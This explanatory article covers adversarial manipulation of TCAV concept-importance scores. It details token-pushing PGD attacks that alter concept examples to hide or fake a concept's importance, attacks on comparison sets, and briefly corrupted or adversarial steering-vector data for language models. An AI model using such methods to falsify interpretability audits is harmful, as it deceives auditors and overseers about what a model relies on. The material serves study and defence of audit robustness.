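# Adversarial manipulation and robustness of concept-based importance scores

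## How TCAV scores a concept, and what an attacker could alter

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a concept that people recognise, such as stripes, matters when a neural network assigns an input to a class, such as zebra. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as an alternative to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output for a single picture and leave the viewer to work out what about those pixels mattered. A TCAV user defines the concept in advance with a few dozen pictures of it, and gets one score between 0 and 1 for a whole class of inputs. The network needs no retraining.

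TCAV scores are useful for auditing models. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in widely used image classifiers, although these had not been trained on gender labels. In a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, they found a high score for aneurysms at the mild grade, although doctors associate aneurysms with a more severe grade. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted wanted it to give aneurysms less weight. If people correct, approve or withdraw models because of these scores, someone may have a reason to falsify them. The scores are also known to be fragile. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that they can shift with small changes to the concept's examples, the choice of auditing dataset or adversarial perturbation of the inputs. Most of the evidence on deliberate falsification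 comes from image classifiers, and the evidence for several kinds of attack comes from only one or two papers.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network classifier is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. For an image, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one number per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The numbers a middle layer produces for an image are the image's activations at that layer. A layer with $m$ units produces $m$ activations, so it represents each image as a point in an $m$-dimensional space.

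Let $f_l$ be the part of the network up to layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ the part from there to the logit of class $k$. The gradient of $h_{l,k}$ at the activations of an image $x$, $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$, contains one slope per unit, which is how fast the logit of class $k$ rises when that unit's activation increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For a direction that mixes several units, the slope is the dot product of the gradient with the direction (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). TCAV adds only a way to find a direction that represents a human concept.

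### The procedure

The user starts with a set of concept examples, which show the concept, and a set of non-concept examples, which do not and are often random photographs. The sets can be small. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues took 30 images per concept from a search engine. The concept does not have to be a class that the network predicts or a label in its training data.

Both sets then go through the network as far as layer $l$, which gives two groups of activation vectors. A linear classifier, trained to tell the groups apart, places a flat boundary between them. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v$, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept side. High classifier accuracy means that the layer encodes the concept, but the network may not use it. For example, a layer may encode the colour of the sky without any effect on whether the output is "zebra".

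Use is what the next quantity is for. Take a set $X_k$ of images of class $k$, the explained images, and compute for each its sensitivity score:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive value means that a small step from the image's activations towards the concept raises the logit of the class. The TCAV score is the share of explained images for which this holds:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

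In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral, and near 0 as mostly negative. But TCAV counts a sensitivity of exactly zero as if it were negative, so a concept with no effect on any image would score 0 and look like a concept that opposes the class.

Any two sets of pictures will yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the computation with fresh non-concept examples, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. The final score is commonly the average over the runs, which Wenkmann and Garreau call the multi-run TCAV score in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). In the original experiments, the test eliminated a spurious high score for "dotted" in zebras at one layer. The test guards against chance results,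 but the runs differ only in their non-concept examples, so if someone has tampered with the concept examples, the same tampered pictures are used in every run.

TCAV can work well when nobody interferes with it. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly whether it had relied on the image or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched this evidence. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps for two of the networks and were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

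### The simplest direction, and a worked example

Several kinds of linear classifier will do for the second step, among them support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression. The simplest way to get a direction involves no fitting at all. Average the activations of the concept examples, average those of the non-concept examples, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i=1}^{n_C} a_i^{C} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_N}\sum_{j=1}^{n_N} a_j^{N}$$

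Here $a_i^C$ and $a_j^N$ are the activations of the $n_C$ concept examples and the $n_N$ non-concept examples. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, study this difference-of-means CAV under the name PatternCAV. Its expected value is the difference between the two true means, and its random scatter shrinks as either set grows. They also show that, with sets of equal size, a newer variant called FastCAV is exactly half of PatternCAV, and ridge regression with a strong penalty on large weights gives approximately half of it. All three therefore point in the same or nearly the same direction. The non-concept mean affects this direction as much as the concept mean does, even though users tend to choose the concept pictures with care and the others at random.

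The numbers in this example are invented. A layer has two units. The concept examples have mean activation (3, 1) and the non-concept examples (1, 1), so the CAV is (2, 0). The second column of the table gives the gradients for five explained images, and the third gives their sensitivity scores. The last two columns repeat the calculation after an attacker has moved the concept mean.

| Explained image | Gradient | Concept mean (3, 1), CAV (2, 0) | Concept mean (3, 1.55), CAV (2, 0.55) | Concept mean (1, 3), CAV (0, 2) |
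|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 2 | 2.11 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.5) | 1.6 | 1.325 | −1 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.55 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.3, −1) | 0.6 | 0.05 | −2 |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| **TCAV score** | | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Magnitude score** | | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

With the honest CAV, four of the five sensitivities are positive and the TCAV score is 0.8. The bottom row holds a second way of summing up the same five numbers, the magnitude score, which averages them and ignores how many are positive:

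$$\text{Magnitude} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} S(x)$$

Kim and colleagues briefly mention that a metric of this sort is possible. The magnitude score and the TCAV score can diverge. A small shift of the concept mean, to (3, 1.55), raises the fifth image's sensitivity just above zero and the TCAV score to 1.0, while the magnitude score hardly changes. A large shift, to (1, 3), reduces the magnitude score to almost zero but the TCAV score only to 0.6, because large positive and negative sensitivities cancel in the average, whereas the TCAV score counts each image equally regardless of the size of its sensitivity. Moving the non-concept mean from (1, 1) to (3, −1) instead would give the same CAV as the large shift, (0, 2), and so the same scores.

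The magnitude score also depends on the length of the CAV. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity with a CAV of length 1, but the CAV (2, 0) has length 2. Rescaling it to (1, 0) halves the magnitude score to 0.5 and leaves the TCAV score at 0.8. Magnitude scores are therefore comparable only if their CAVs are scaled in the same way.

Published attacks do not all use the same score. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022), the first paper to attack concept-based methods, reports magnitude scores. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applied one of Brown and Kvinge's attacks to a different pair, the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra", and reported the share of positive signs, which rose from 0.52 to 0.96 at the attacked layer. The 2025 attack by Schnoor and colleagues also targets the share of positive signs. It is not safe to infer a large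 drop in one score from a large drop in the other.

Scores also vary with the software used. Brown and Kvinge ran TCAV with Captum, a library of explanation tools, whose current code computes the magnitude score as the plain mean given above. Captum's documentation instead divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of all their absolute values. On the honest column of the table, that gives 5.2/5.4, or about 0.96, instead of 1.0. The official TCAV code differs from the paper too, according to *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, a reference page for the PyTorch Concepts library. It differentiates the cross-entropy loss, an error measure that depends on the logits of all the classes, whereas the paper prescribes differentiating the class output. A concept that raises the zebra logit but raises the horse logit more can therefore count as positive under the paper's definition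 and negative under the code's.

### Four inputs, two aims

Brown and Kvinge, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, treat any concept-based method as a rule with four inputs and one output:

$$E = T(M, P, N, I)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $P$ the set of concept examples (Brown and Kvinge's "positive tokens"), $N$ the set of non-concept examples, $I$ the input to be explained, and $E$ the explanation. For TCAV, $I$ is the set of images of one class and $E$ is a single number. An attacker could falsify that number by altering $M$, $P$, $N$ or $I$. Brown and Kvinge tested only attacks on the concept examples and left the rest to later work.

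An attacker may want a false score either to make an irrelevant concept look important or to hide a concept the model relies on. Brown and Kvinge illustrate both aims with a classifier for stop signs, which are red in North America. Making "red" look unimportant gives users a reason to distrust a model that works properly. So does making "blue sky" look important, since the weather should not affect whether something is a stop sign. In both examples, the attacker is an outsider who wants to discredit the model. A developer facing an audit wants the model to look good, and can pursue the same two aims for that purpose. A classifier that depends on gender looks better if gender scores as neutral and some respectable concept scores high.

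The literature classifies attacks slightly differently, as targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack makes one concept score like another that the attacker chooses, as when "blue sky" gets the score that "red" should have. An untargeted attack moves the score as far as possible from its true value, in any direction. An attacker would normally need a targeted attack to promote an irrelevant concept, but can hide an important one with an untargeted attack, because almost any change to an important concept's score lowers it.

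The four routes require different kinds of access. For attacks on the concept examples, Brown and Kvinge assume that the attacker can read and change those files, before or after the user collects them, and has at least a surrogate model, a stand-in on which to prepare the attack. They call these examples a single point of failure because researchers share and reuse small concept sets, so a single intrusion can distort every later explanation that uses them.

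To alter the non-concept examples, an attacker needs some control over how the comparison set is chosen or edited. Schnoor and colleagues' 2025 attack exploits TCAV's dependence on that set, but it assumes a worst case in which the attacker manipulates activations inside the network directly. An attacker who controls only image files would still have to find images that produce such activations.

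To alter the explained images, an attacker must be able to change the inputs that a finished model receives. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this testing data control in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TCAV gives some protection because it pools many images. Altering one image can move the TCAV score by at most one divided by the number of images, which is 0.2 in the worked example and 0.01 with a hundred images. The magnitude score has no such limit, so one extreme sensitivity can dominate the mean.

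Finally, model manipulation changes the weights so that explanations change while predictions stay nearly the same. The attacker needs control over the model, which is hard for an outsider to get, but a developer or supplier already has it.

Apart from access, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the architecture. Researchers use this strong assumption mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system except, perhaps, its answers to queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An attacker who lacks full knowledge can prepare an attack on a surrogate model, because an attack prepared on one network often works on another.

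### Adversarial perturbations and projected gradient descent

Most of these routes use adversarial perturbations, a technique from attacks on classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause a large change in a network's output. In the classic case, the network assigns a changed photograph to a different class, even though the photograph looks the same to a person.

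*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of a "small" perturbation. For each input $x$, it fixes a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations. For images, this set commonly lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to a limit $\varepsilon$. This is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in absolute value. Brown and Kvinge set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this allows a shift of up to eight levels.

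The attacker then has an optimisation problem. When the aim is a wrong classification, the quantity to push up is the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

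The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss. The sign function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only that direction, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The process repeats from the new image, for 20 rounds in Brown and Kvinge's experiments. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. It needs less computation but is usually weaker, because the gradient at the starting point may not predict the loss well at the edge of the allowed region.

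PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To see how far it falls short, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five examples, using networks trained on two standard sets of small images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. The evidence for this is empirical and concerns classification loss, not concept scores. So although a successful attack proves that a method is vulnerable, an attack may fail only because the attacker chose a poor objective or stopped too soon.

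To attack a concept score with PGD, an attacker has to replace the loss with another quantity. The TCAV score itself is awkward to use because it is a count. A small change to a pixel almost always leaves the count the same, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. In their 2025 attack, Schnoor and colleagues replace the hard count with a smooth curve, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. In Brown and Kvinge's attack, token pushing, PGD alters each concept example so that its activations move towards a chosen point, which shifts the CAV. The score is not part of this objective.

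## Altering the concept examples: stripes made irrelevant to zebras

Brown and Kvinge posted the token-pushing attack online in October 2021, revised the paper in July 2022 and published it at a 2023 workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Nearly everything known about attacks that alter the concept examples comes from their experiments. The exception is a re-run by He and colleagues, which covered one concept and one class.

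### The attacker's objective

An attacker ultimately wants the explanation to change. Keep $M$, $P$, $N$ and $I$ for the model, concept examples, non-concept examples and explained images, write $\hat P$ for the altered concept examples, and let $F$ measure how far apart two explanations are. An untargeted attacker then wants to maximise

$$F\big(T(M,P,N,I),\; T(M,\hat P,N,I)\big)$$

A targeted attacker has a different concept in mind, with examples $P'$ and $N'$, and wants to minimise

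$$F\big(T(M,P',N',I),\; T(M,\hat P,N,I)\big)$$

Both must keep every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

To solve either problem directly, the attacker would have to know which concept method the auditor will use, and then work out how each pixel affects a linear classifier that nobody has trained yet. Brown and Kvinge use a simpler objective. The attacker picks a layer $l$ and a point $\mu$ in its activation space. For each concept image $x_i$ separately, PGD then looks for the allowed perturbation that brings the image's activations closest to that point:

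$$\delta_i = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; \|f_l(x_i + \delta) - \mu\|$$

In the untargeted attack, $\mu$ is the average activation, or centroid, of a large set of images unrelated to the concept. In the targeted attack, it is the centroid of images showing the concept to be imitated. Earlier attacks on classifiers had also aimed at hidden layers, but applying the technique to the concept set was new.

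### Why moving the examples moves the score

For the difference-of-means CAV, a little algebra shows why this objective changes the score without containing it. Let $\hat a_i$ be the activations of the $n$ altered images, $\mu_N$ the non-concept mean and $\mu_{C'}$ the centroid of the concept to be imitated. The attacked CAV is $\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat a_i - \mu_N$, and the honest CAV of the imitated concept is $v' = \mu_{C'} - \mu_N$. Subtracting one from the other removes the non-concept mean:

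$$\|\hat v - v'\| = \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat a_i - \mu_{C'})\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\hat a_i - \mu_{C'}\|$$

The right-hand side is the average of the distances that PGD tries to minimize. If that average is $d$, the attacked CAV lies within $d$ of the imitated one, and each explained image's sensitivity score differs from its score for the imitated concept by at most $d$ times the length of that image's gradient. The error in the CAV carries over to any other method that relies on it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which method the auditor will choose.

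In the untargeted attack, the unrelated images and the non-concept examples are usually both random photographs, so their centroids nearly coincide. As the concept examples approach that common centroid, the CAV shrinks towards zero, and its direction comes to depend on where PGD happened to stop and on chance differences between the two random samples.

The invented two-unit example illustrates both effects. The mean activation was (3, 1) for the "striped" examples and (1, 1) for the non-concept examples. Suppose the untargeted attack moves the striped mean to (1.1, 0.8), which changes the CAV to (0.1, −0.2). Suppose also that a second concept, "corgi", has mean (1, 1.5), and that a targeted attack moves it to (2.6, 1.1), close to the original striped mean.

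| Explained image | Gradient | Striped, honest: CAV (2, 0) | Striped, after untargeted attack: CAV (0.1, −0.2) | Corgi, honest: CAV (0, 0.5) | Corgi, after targeted attack: CAV (1.6, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 2 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 1.62 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.5) | 1.6 | 0.18 | −0.25 | 1.23 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 1 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | (0.3, −1) | 0.6 | 0.23 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.09 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
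| **TCAV score** | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Magnitude score** | | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

After the targeted attack, corgis have the same TCAV score as stripes and most of the magnitude score that stripes have. After the untargeted attack, the magnitude score for stripes falls from 1.0 to 0.046, but their TCAV score of 0.6 depends on where the striped mean happened to land. If it had landed at (0.9, 1.2), the TCAV score would be 0.4. At (1.1, 1), the score would still be 0.8, because the CAV would point in exactly the same direction as the one from unaltered examples and only be twenty times shorter. An untargeted attacker can therefore reliably shrink the magnitude score of a difference-of-means CAV, but has much less control over the TCAV score.

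The shorter CAV also accounts for part of the fall in magnitude. With both CAVs rescaled to length 1, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.21, a smaller but still large fall. Brown and Kvinge fitted a linear classifier by stochastic gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, which determines the CAV's length differently, so the example explains the direction of their results but cannot predict the size.

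### The zebra experiment

The main experiment used InceptionV1, a network trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Brown and Kvinge took 40 pictures of the texture "striped" from the Describable Textures Dataset as concept examples, and 70 sets of 50 random ImageNet photographs as non-concept examples. The unrelated centroid was computed from another 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. The explained images were ones that the network classified as zebras.

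The researchers ran the attack on the striped pictures for each layer, from early (mixed3a) to late (mixed4d). They then computed the magnitude score 70 times, once per non-concept set, with the original and the altered pictures, at the attacked layer and at others. The results form a grid whose columns give the layer at which TCAV measured the score.

| Concept pictures | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
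|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attack aimed at the logits | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Attack aimed at mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Attack aimed at mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Attack aimed at mixed4a | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Attack aimed at mixed4b | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Attack aimed at mixed4c | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
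| Attack aimed at mixed4d | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Every attack lowers every score, and the average over the four columns is 0.73 for the original pictures and 0.30 for the attacks on middle layers. Random noise lowers the scores far less at three of the four layers, so choosing the perturbation carefully matters there. At mixed3b, however, noise alone lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.62, roughly half the drop the attacks cause. Brown and Kvinge do not state how strong the noise was, so the comparison is only rough.

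The attacker does not seem to need to know which layer the auditor will examine. The attack aimed at the matching layer never gives the lowest score in its column, and at mixed3a it is the weakest of the six attacks on middle layers. This is odd because the algebra above applies to the layer where the attacker moves the activations. The margins of error are as wide as 0.11 and the table covers one concept and one class, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

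Whether stripes now look irrelevant is less clear, because it depends on how the scores were computed. If they are means, as Brown and Kvinge define them, zero is neutral, and values between 0.17 and 0.44 still count stripes in favour of zebra, though much less than before. If they are the ratio described in Captum's documentation, 0.5 is neutral, and the attacked scores would make stripes look like evidence against zebra. The current Captum code suggests the mean, but in its accompanying sample output the magnitude scores of a concept and its comparison set add up to 1, as shares would but means of opposite CAVs would not. The table omits the scores for random concept sets at the same layers, which would settle how to read it.

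The repeated runs rule out the objection that the result might depend on a lucky choice of non-concept pictures, but they cannot show how much it would vary with another 40 striped pictures. Kim and colleagues' significance test also doesn't protect the auditor from this attack. If an attacker has made "striped" behave like a random set of pictures, discarding the concept because it fails the test is what the attacker wants.

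### Snakes, birds and honeycombs

Brown and Kvinge repeated the untargeted attack on the concept "scaly" for green snakes, hognose snakes, water snakes and king snakes. The magnitude score fell for all four, but unevenly. For green snakes, it hardly changed at mixed3b but dropped sharply at mixed4a, the next layer. An attacker who cannot predict which layer will be used may therefore get a much smaller effect than the zebra table suggests.

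They also attacked a bird species classifier, a ResNet-18, which has a different architecture from InceptionV1. The concepts came from labels in the birds dataset, such as a needle-shaped bill or red as the main colour, and the experiment paired them with 70 species. The plotted results cover three concepts and one species, Brewer's blackbird, and show that the scores again changed significantly. This is some evidence that the attack does not depend on texture pictures or on ImageNet classes.

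The targeted experiment, which gave the paper its title, tried to make corgis, dumbbells and the texture "bubbly" look important to the class "honeycomb", though none of them is connected to it. The attack pushed each concept's pictures towards the centroid of "honeycombed" textures. All three magnitude scores rose above their values without the attack at all six layers that Brown and Kvinge plotted, so someone who trusted the result would conclude that the network uses the concept of corgis to recognise honeycombs.

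The results cover only three concepts, all with the same class and the same concept to imitate, "honeycombed". The plot also omits the score of "honeycombed" without the attack. It therefore shows that the attack made irrelevant concepts appear important, but not how closely they came to resemble "honeycombed", which was the attack's formal aim.

### Stripes against dots

An auditor can use relative TCAV to compare stripes with a rival concept, such as dots, by replacing the random non-concept examples with examples of that rival. The test then measures whether moving from dots towards stripes raises the zebra logit. For InceptionV1 with the unaltered pictures, stripes scored well above both dots and zigzags.

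After an untargeted attack on the striped pictures, Brown and Kvinge found that dots were far more important than stripes at all three layers they examined. Zigzags became much more important than stripes at mixed4c and slightly more important at mixed4d and mixed4e.

The geometry suggests why the attack reverses the ranking when it might have produced a tie. With a difference-of-means CAV, the honest direction is $\mu_{\text{striped}} - \mu_{\text{dotted}}$. The attack replaces the striped mean with something close to the centroid of unrelated pictures, $\mu_U$, and the direction becomes roughly

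$$\mu_U - \mu_{\text{dotted}} = -(\mu_{\text{dotted}} - \mu_U)$$

This is the ordinary CAV for dots with its direction reversed. It no longer shrinks towards zero, because the rival concept's pictures lie away from the random ones. The test now compares random pictures with dots, although the auditor believes it compares stripes with dots. Dots therefore score higher than stripes if they contribute anything at all to the zebra class.

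### Attacks prepared on another network

To test whether pictures altered using a surrogate model would also work against other networks, Brown and Kvinge took the striped pictures they had altered for InceptionV1 and used them, unchanged, to run TCAV on MobileNetV2 and a Vision Transformer. MobileNetV2 is a compact network of a type related to InceptionV1. The Vision Transformer differs much more because it processes an image as a sequence of patches. They measured the three MobileNetV2 layers where the usual sign-based test had found an effect of stripes, and every second transformer block from 2 to 10.

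The magnitude score for stripes and zebras fell significantly at every layer tested except block 4 of the transformer, so the same altered files can mislead audits of several networks. But all three networks were trained on ImageNet, and an attacker who has to guess the training data as well as the architecture may have less success. The test also covered only the untargeted attack on a single pair. To hide a concept, an attacker only has to remove what its pictures have in common. Promoting a concept requires adding something specific to them, and no published experiment shows whether a surrogate model is enough for that.

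### Feature visualisation, and a comparison with noise

If the attack corrupts the CAV, it should also disrupt other methods that use one. Brown and Kvinge tested this on faceted feature visualisation, which generates a picture to show what a single neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, for instance boats and the legs of cats. The faceted method therefore uses a CAV to steer the picture towards one concept at a time. It searches for the image $x$ that maximises

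$$f_{l,i}(x) + v \cdot \big(f_l(x) \odot \nabla f_{l,i}(x)\big)$$

where $f_{l,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term makes the neuron respond strongly, and the second favours images whose activations point along the CAV.

They generated pictures for every channel neuron in four layers of InceptionV1 under five conditions: with no concept, with two different clean sets of striped pictures, with noisy striped pictures, and with attacked ones. They compared the results using a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much two collections of pictures differ in the features that another network extracts from them. A distance of zero means no measurable difference.

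| Distance between visualisations | No concept | Clean set 1 | Clean set 2 | Noisy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set 1 | 1.08 | | | |
| Clean set 2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | | |
| Noisy set | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.14 | |
| Attacked set | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.36 |

Brown and Kvinge correctly conclude that the attack changes the output far more than ordinary variation does. The attacked visualisations lie 1.39 and 1.34 from the clean ones, which lie only 0.26 from each other. But by this measure, the attack has much the same effect as Gaussian noise, which produces distances of 1.21 and 1.14. The attacked and noisy visualisations are only 0.36 apart, not much more than two clean runs.

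Brown and Kvinge reasonably treat the effect of noise as a sign that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker, but that effect also weakens the case that token pushing in particular defeats feature visualisation. The remaining evidence is a pair of examples for one neuron, in which the attacked pictures no longer resemble stripes or dots, and there is no matching pair made with noise. The TCAV evidence is stronger, because noise barely changes the zebra score at three of the four layers.

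### Looking for the attack with DeepDream

Kim and colleagues proposed checking what a CAV represents with DeepDream, a technique that generates a picture whose activations match a chosen direction. If a CAV for stripes yields a picture full of stripes, the user has some reason to trust it. An auditor might hope that this check would expose a corrupted CAV.

Brown and Kvinge used DeepDream to generate pictures from CAVs for "striped", "honeycombed" and "scaly" at mixed3b and mixed4b, with and without an untargeted attack aimed at mixed4d. The pictures from attacked CAVs looked much like those from clean ones, apart from unnatural colours. In the zebra table, an attack aimed at mixed4d lowered the score for stripes to 0.30 at mixed3b and 0.18 at mixed4b. A CAV can therefore produce a convincing picture of stripes and still give a badly wrong score. Perhaps the attacked CAV keeps enough of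 the original direction for DeepDream to produce stripes, while its other components cancel that direction's effect on the zebra logit, but nobody has checked this.

Brown and Kvinge's DeepDream test was small and covered only untargeted attacks, and they judged the pictures by eye. An auditor who knew to look for the strange colours might be able to detect the attack. A targeted attack might also be easier to catch, because DeepDream could produce a picture of honeycombs from a corgi CAV that had been shifted towards honeycombs.

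### Altering some of the examples

Token pushing, as Brown and Kvinge tested it, alters all the concept pictures. An attacker who can reach only some of them is in a weaker position. Suppose the attacker replaces a share $p$ of the concept examples with others whose mean activation is $\mu'$. The difference-of-means CAV changes from $v$ to

$$v_p = (1-p)\,v + p\,(\mu' - \mu_N)$$

If the replacements are random pictures, $\mu'$ is close to $\mu_N$ and the second term is nearly zero, so the CAV gets shorter but keeps its direction. In the two-unit example, replacing a fifth of the striped pictures with random ones gives a CAV of (1.6, 0), which lowers the magnitude score to 0.8 and leaves the TCAV score at 0.8. The CAV turns only if $\mu'$ differs from $\mu_N$ in a direction other than the CAV's original one.

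*Visual-TCAV* (2024) presents a method that combines concept scores with saliency maps. In one of its tests, adding a few random images to the examples for "striped" and "steeple" did not change the concept's importance much. This is reassuring about examples that are collected carelessly, but it has little bearing on sabotage, because an attacker would not choose the images at random.

Work on language models shows the difference between accidental and coordinated contamination more clearly. Steering a model means adding a direction to its activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The direction is computed from example texts with and without the behaviour, just as for a difference-of-means CAV. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples for six behaviours in three open models. Random text shortened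 the direction but hardly turned it. Swapping the labels of some pairs shortened it much more, as expected, since swapping a share $p$ of the pairs changes the original direction $v$ to $(1-2p)\,v$. Examples of a different behaviour turned the direction and could make the model display that behaviour as well. Steering mostly withstood corruption of up to 10 or 20 per cent of the examples but could deteriorate sharply beyond that.

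Anderson and colleagues could undo much of the damage by replacing the ordinary average with a robust one, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre. Robust averages rely on most of the examples being uncorrupted. Token pushing moves all of the examples together, so there is little reason to expect a robust average to work against it.

Text also has a closer counterpart of token pushing. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed that small wording changes across a shared set of example texts can turn the resulting direction towards an unrelated one, while it still appears to work as advertised.

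Methods that define a concept partly in words may be harder to mislead through pictures. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a multimodal model, which handles both text and images, labels bird photographs for concepts using a written description and some reference pictures. A fifth of the reference pictures were then replaced with ones showing a conflicting concept. Among photographs that lacked the concept being labelled, the model wrongly reported it in 23.2 per cent of those the contamination should have affected and 19.8 per cent of the others. The paper attributes the small difference to the written description, which guided the model more than the pictures did. But nobody optimised the pictures to fool the model, so the test provides little evidence of how it would fare against PGD.

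None of these experiments measured a concept's importance to a text classifier. Brown and Kvinge acknowledge that their work does not cover language, and there appears to be no published token-pushing attack on TCAV scores for text or multimodal models.

### Who could carry out the attack

An auditor can prevent token pushing by taking new photographs or by comparing a downloaded set with a trusted copy. A developer who gives an auditor both a model and a ready-made set of concept pictures is better placed to carry out the attack than an intruder, because the developer has full knowledge of the network and does not need a surrogate model.

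Even then, the perturbations must remain effective until the audit. People often compress or resize concept pictures when they share them, and Brown and Kvinge did not test whether the attack still works afterwards. They show striped pictures from before and after the attack but did not ask anyone to tell them apart. The limit of 8/255 keeps the changes numerically small, but an auditor who inspects 40 pictures closely might still notice them.

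An attacker with no access to the concept pictures can try to change the CAV's direction by manipulating the non-concept examples, an approach that Schnoor and colleagues later explored.

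## Altering the comparison examples: the same concept with a different score

Schnoor and colleagues (2025) call the choice of non-concept examples rather arbitrary and say its influence has been largely overlooked. Their attack appears to be the only published one that exploits this choice.

### How the comparison set fixes the direction

Suppose that concept activations have true mean $\mu_C$ and non-concept activations $\mu_N$. Let $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$ be their covariances, matrices that record how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. For $n_C$ and $n_N$ independently drawn examples, the difference-of-means CAV, or PatternCAV, has

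$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

The mean gives the CAV's average direction, which depends on $\mu_N$ as much as on $\mu_C$. Larger sets reduce the covariance, the random scatter around that average, but do not change the mean. A user who collects more pictures from a biased source therefore gets a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

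FastCAV points from the mean of the two sets combined to the concept mean. In 2026, Schnoor and colleagues showed that it equals PatternCAV multiplied by $n_N/(n_C+n_N)$, so the two always have the same direction and give the same TCAV score, even when the sets differ in size.

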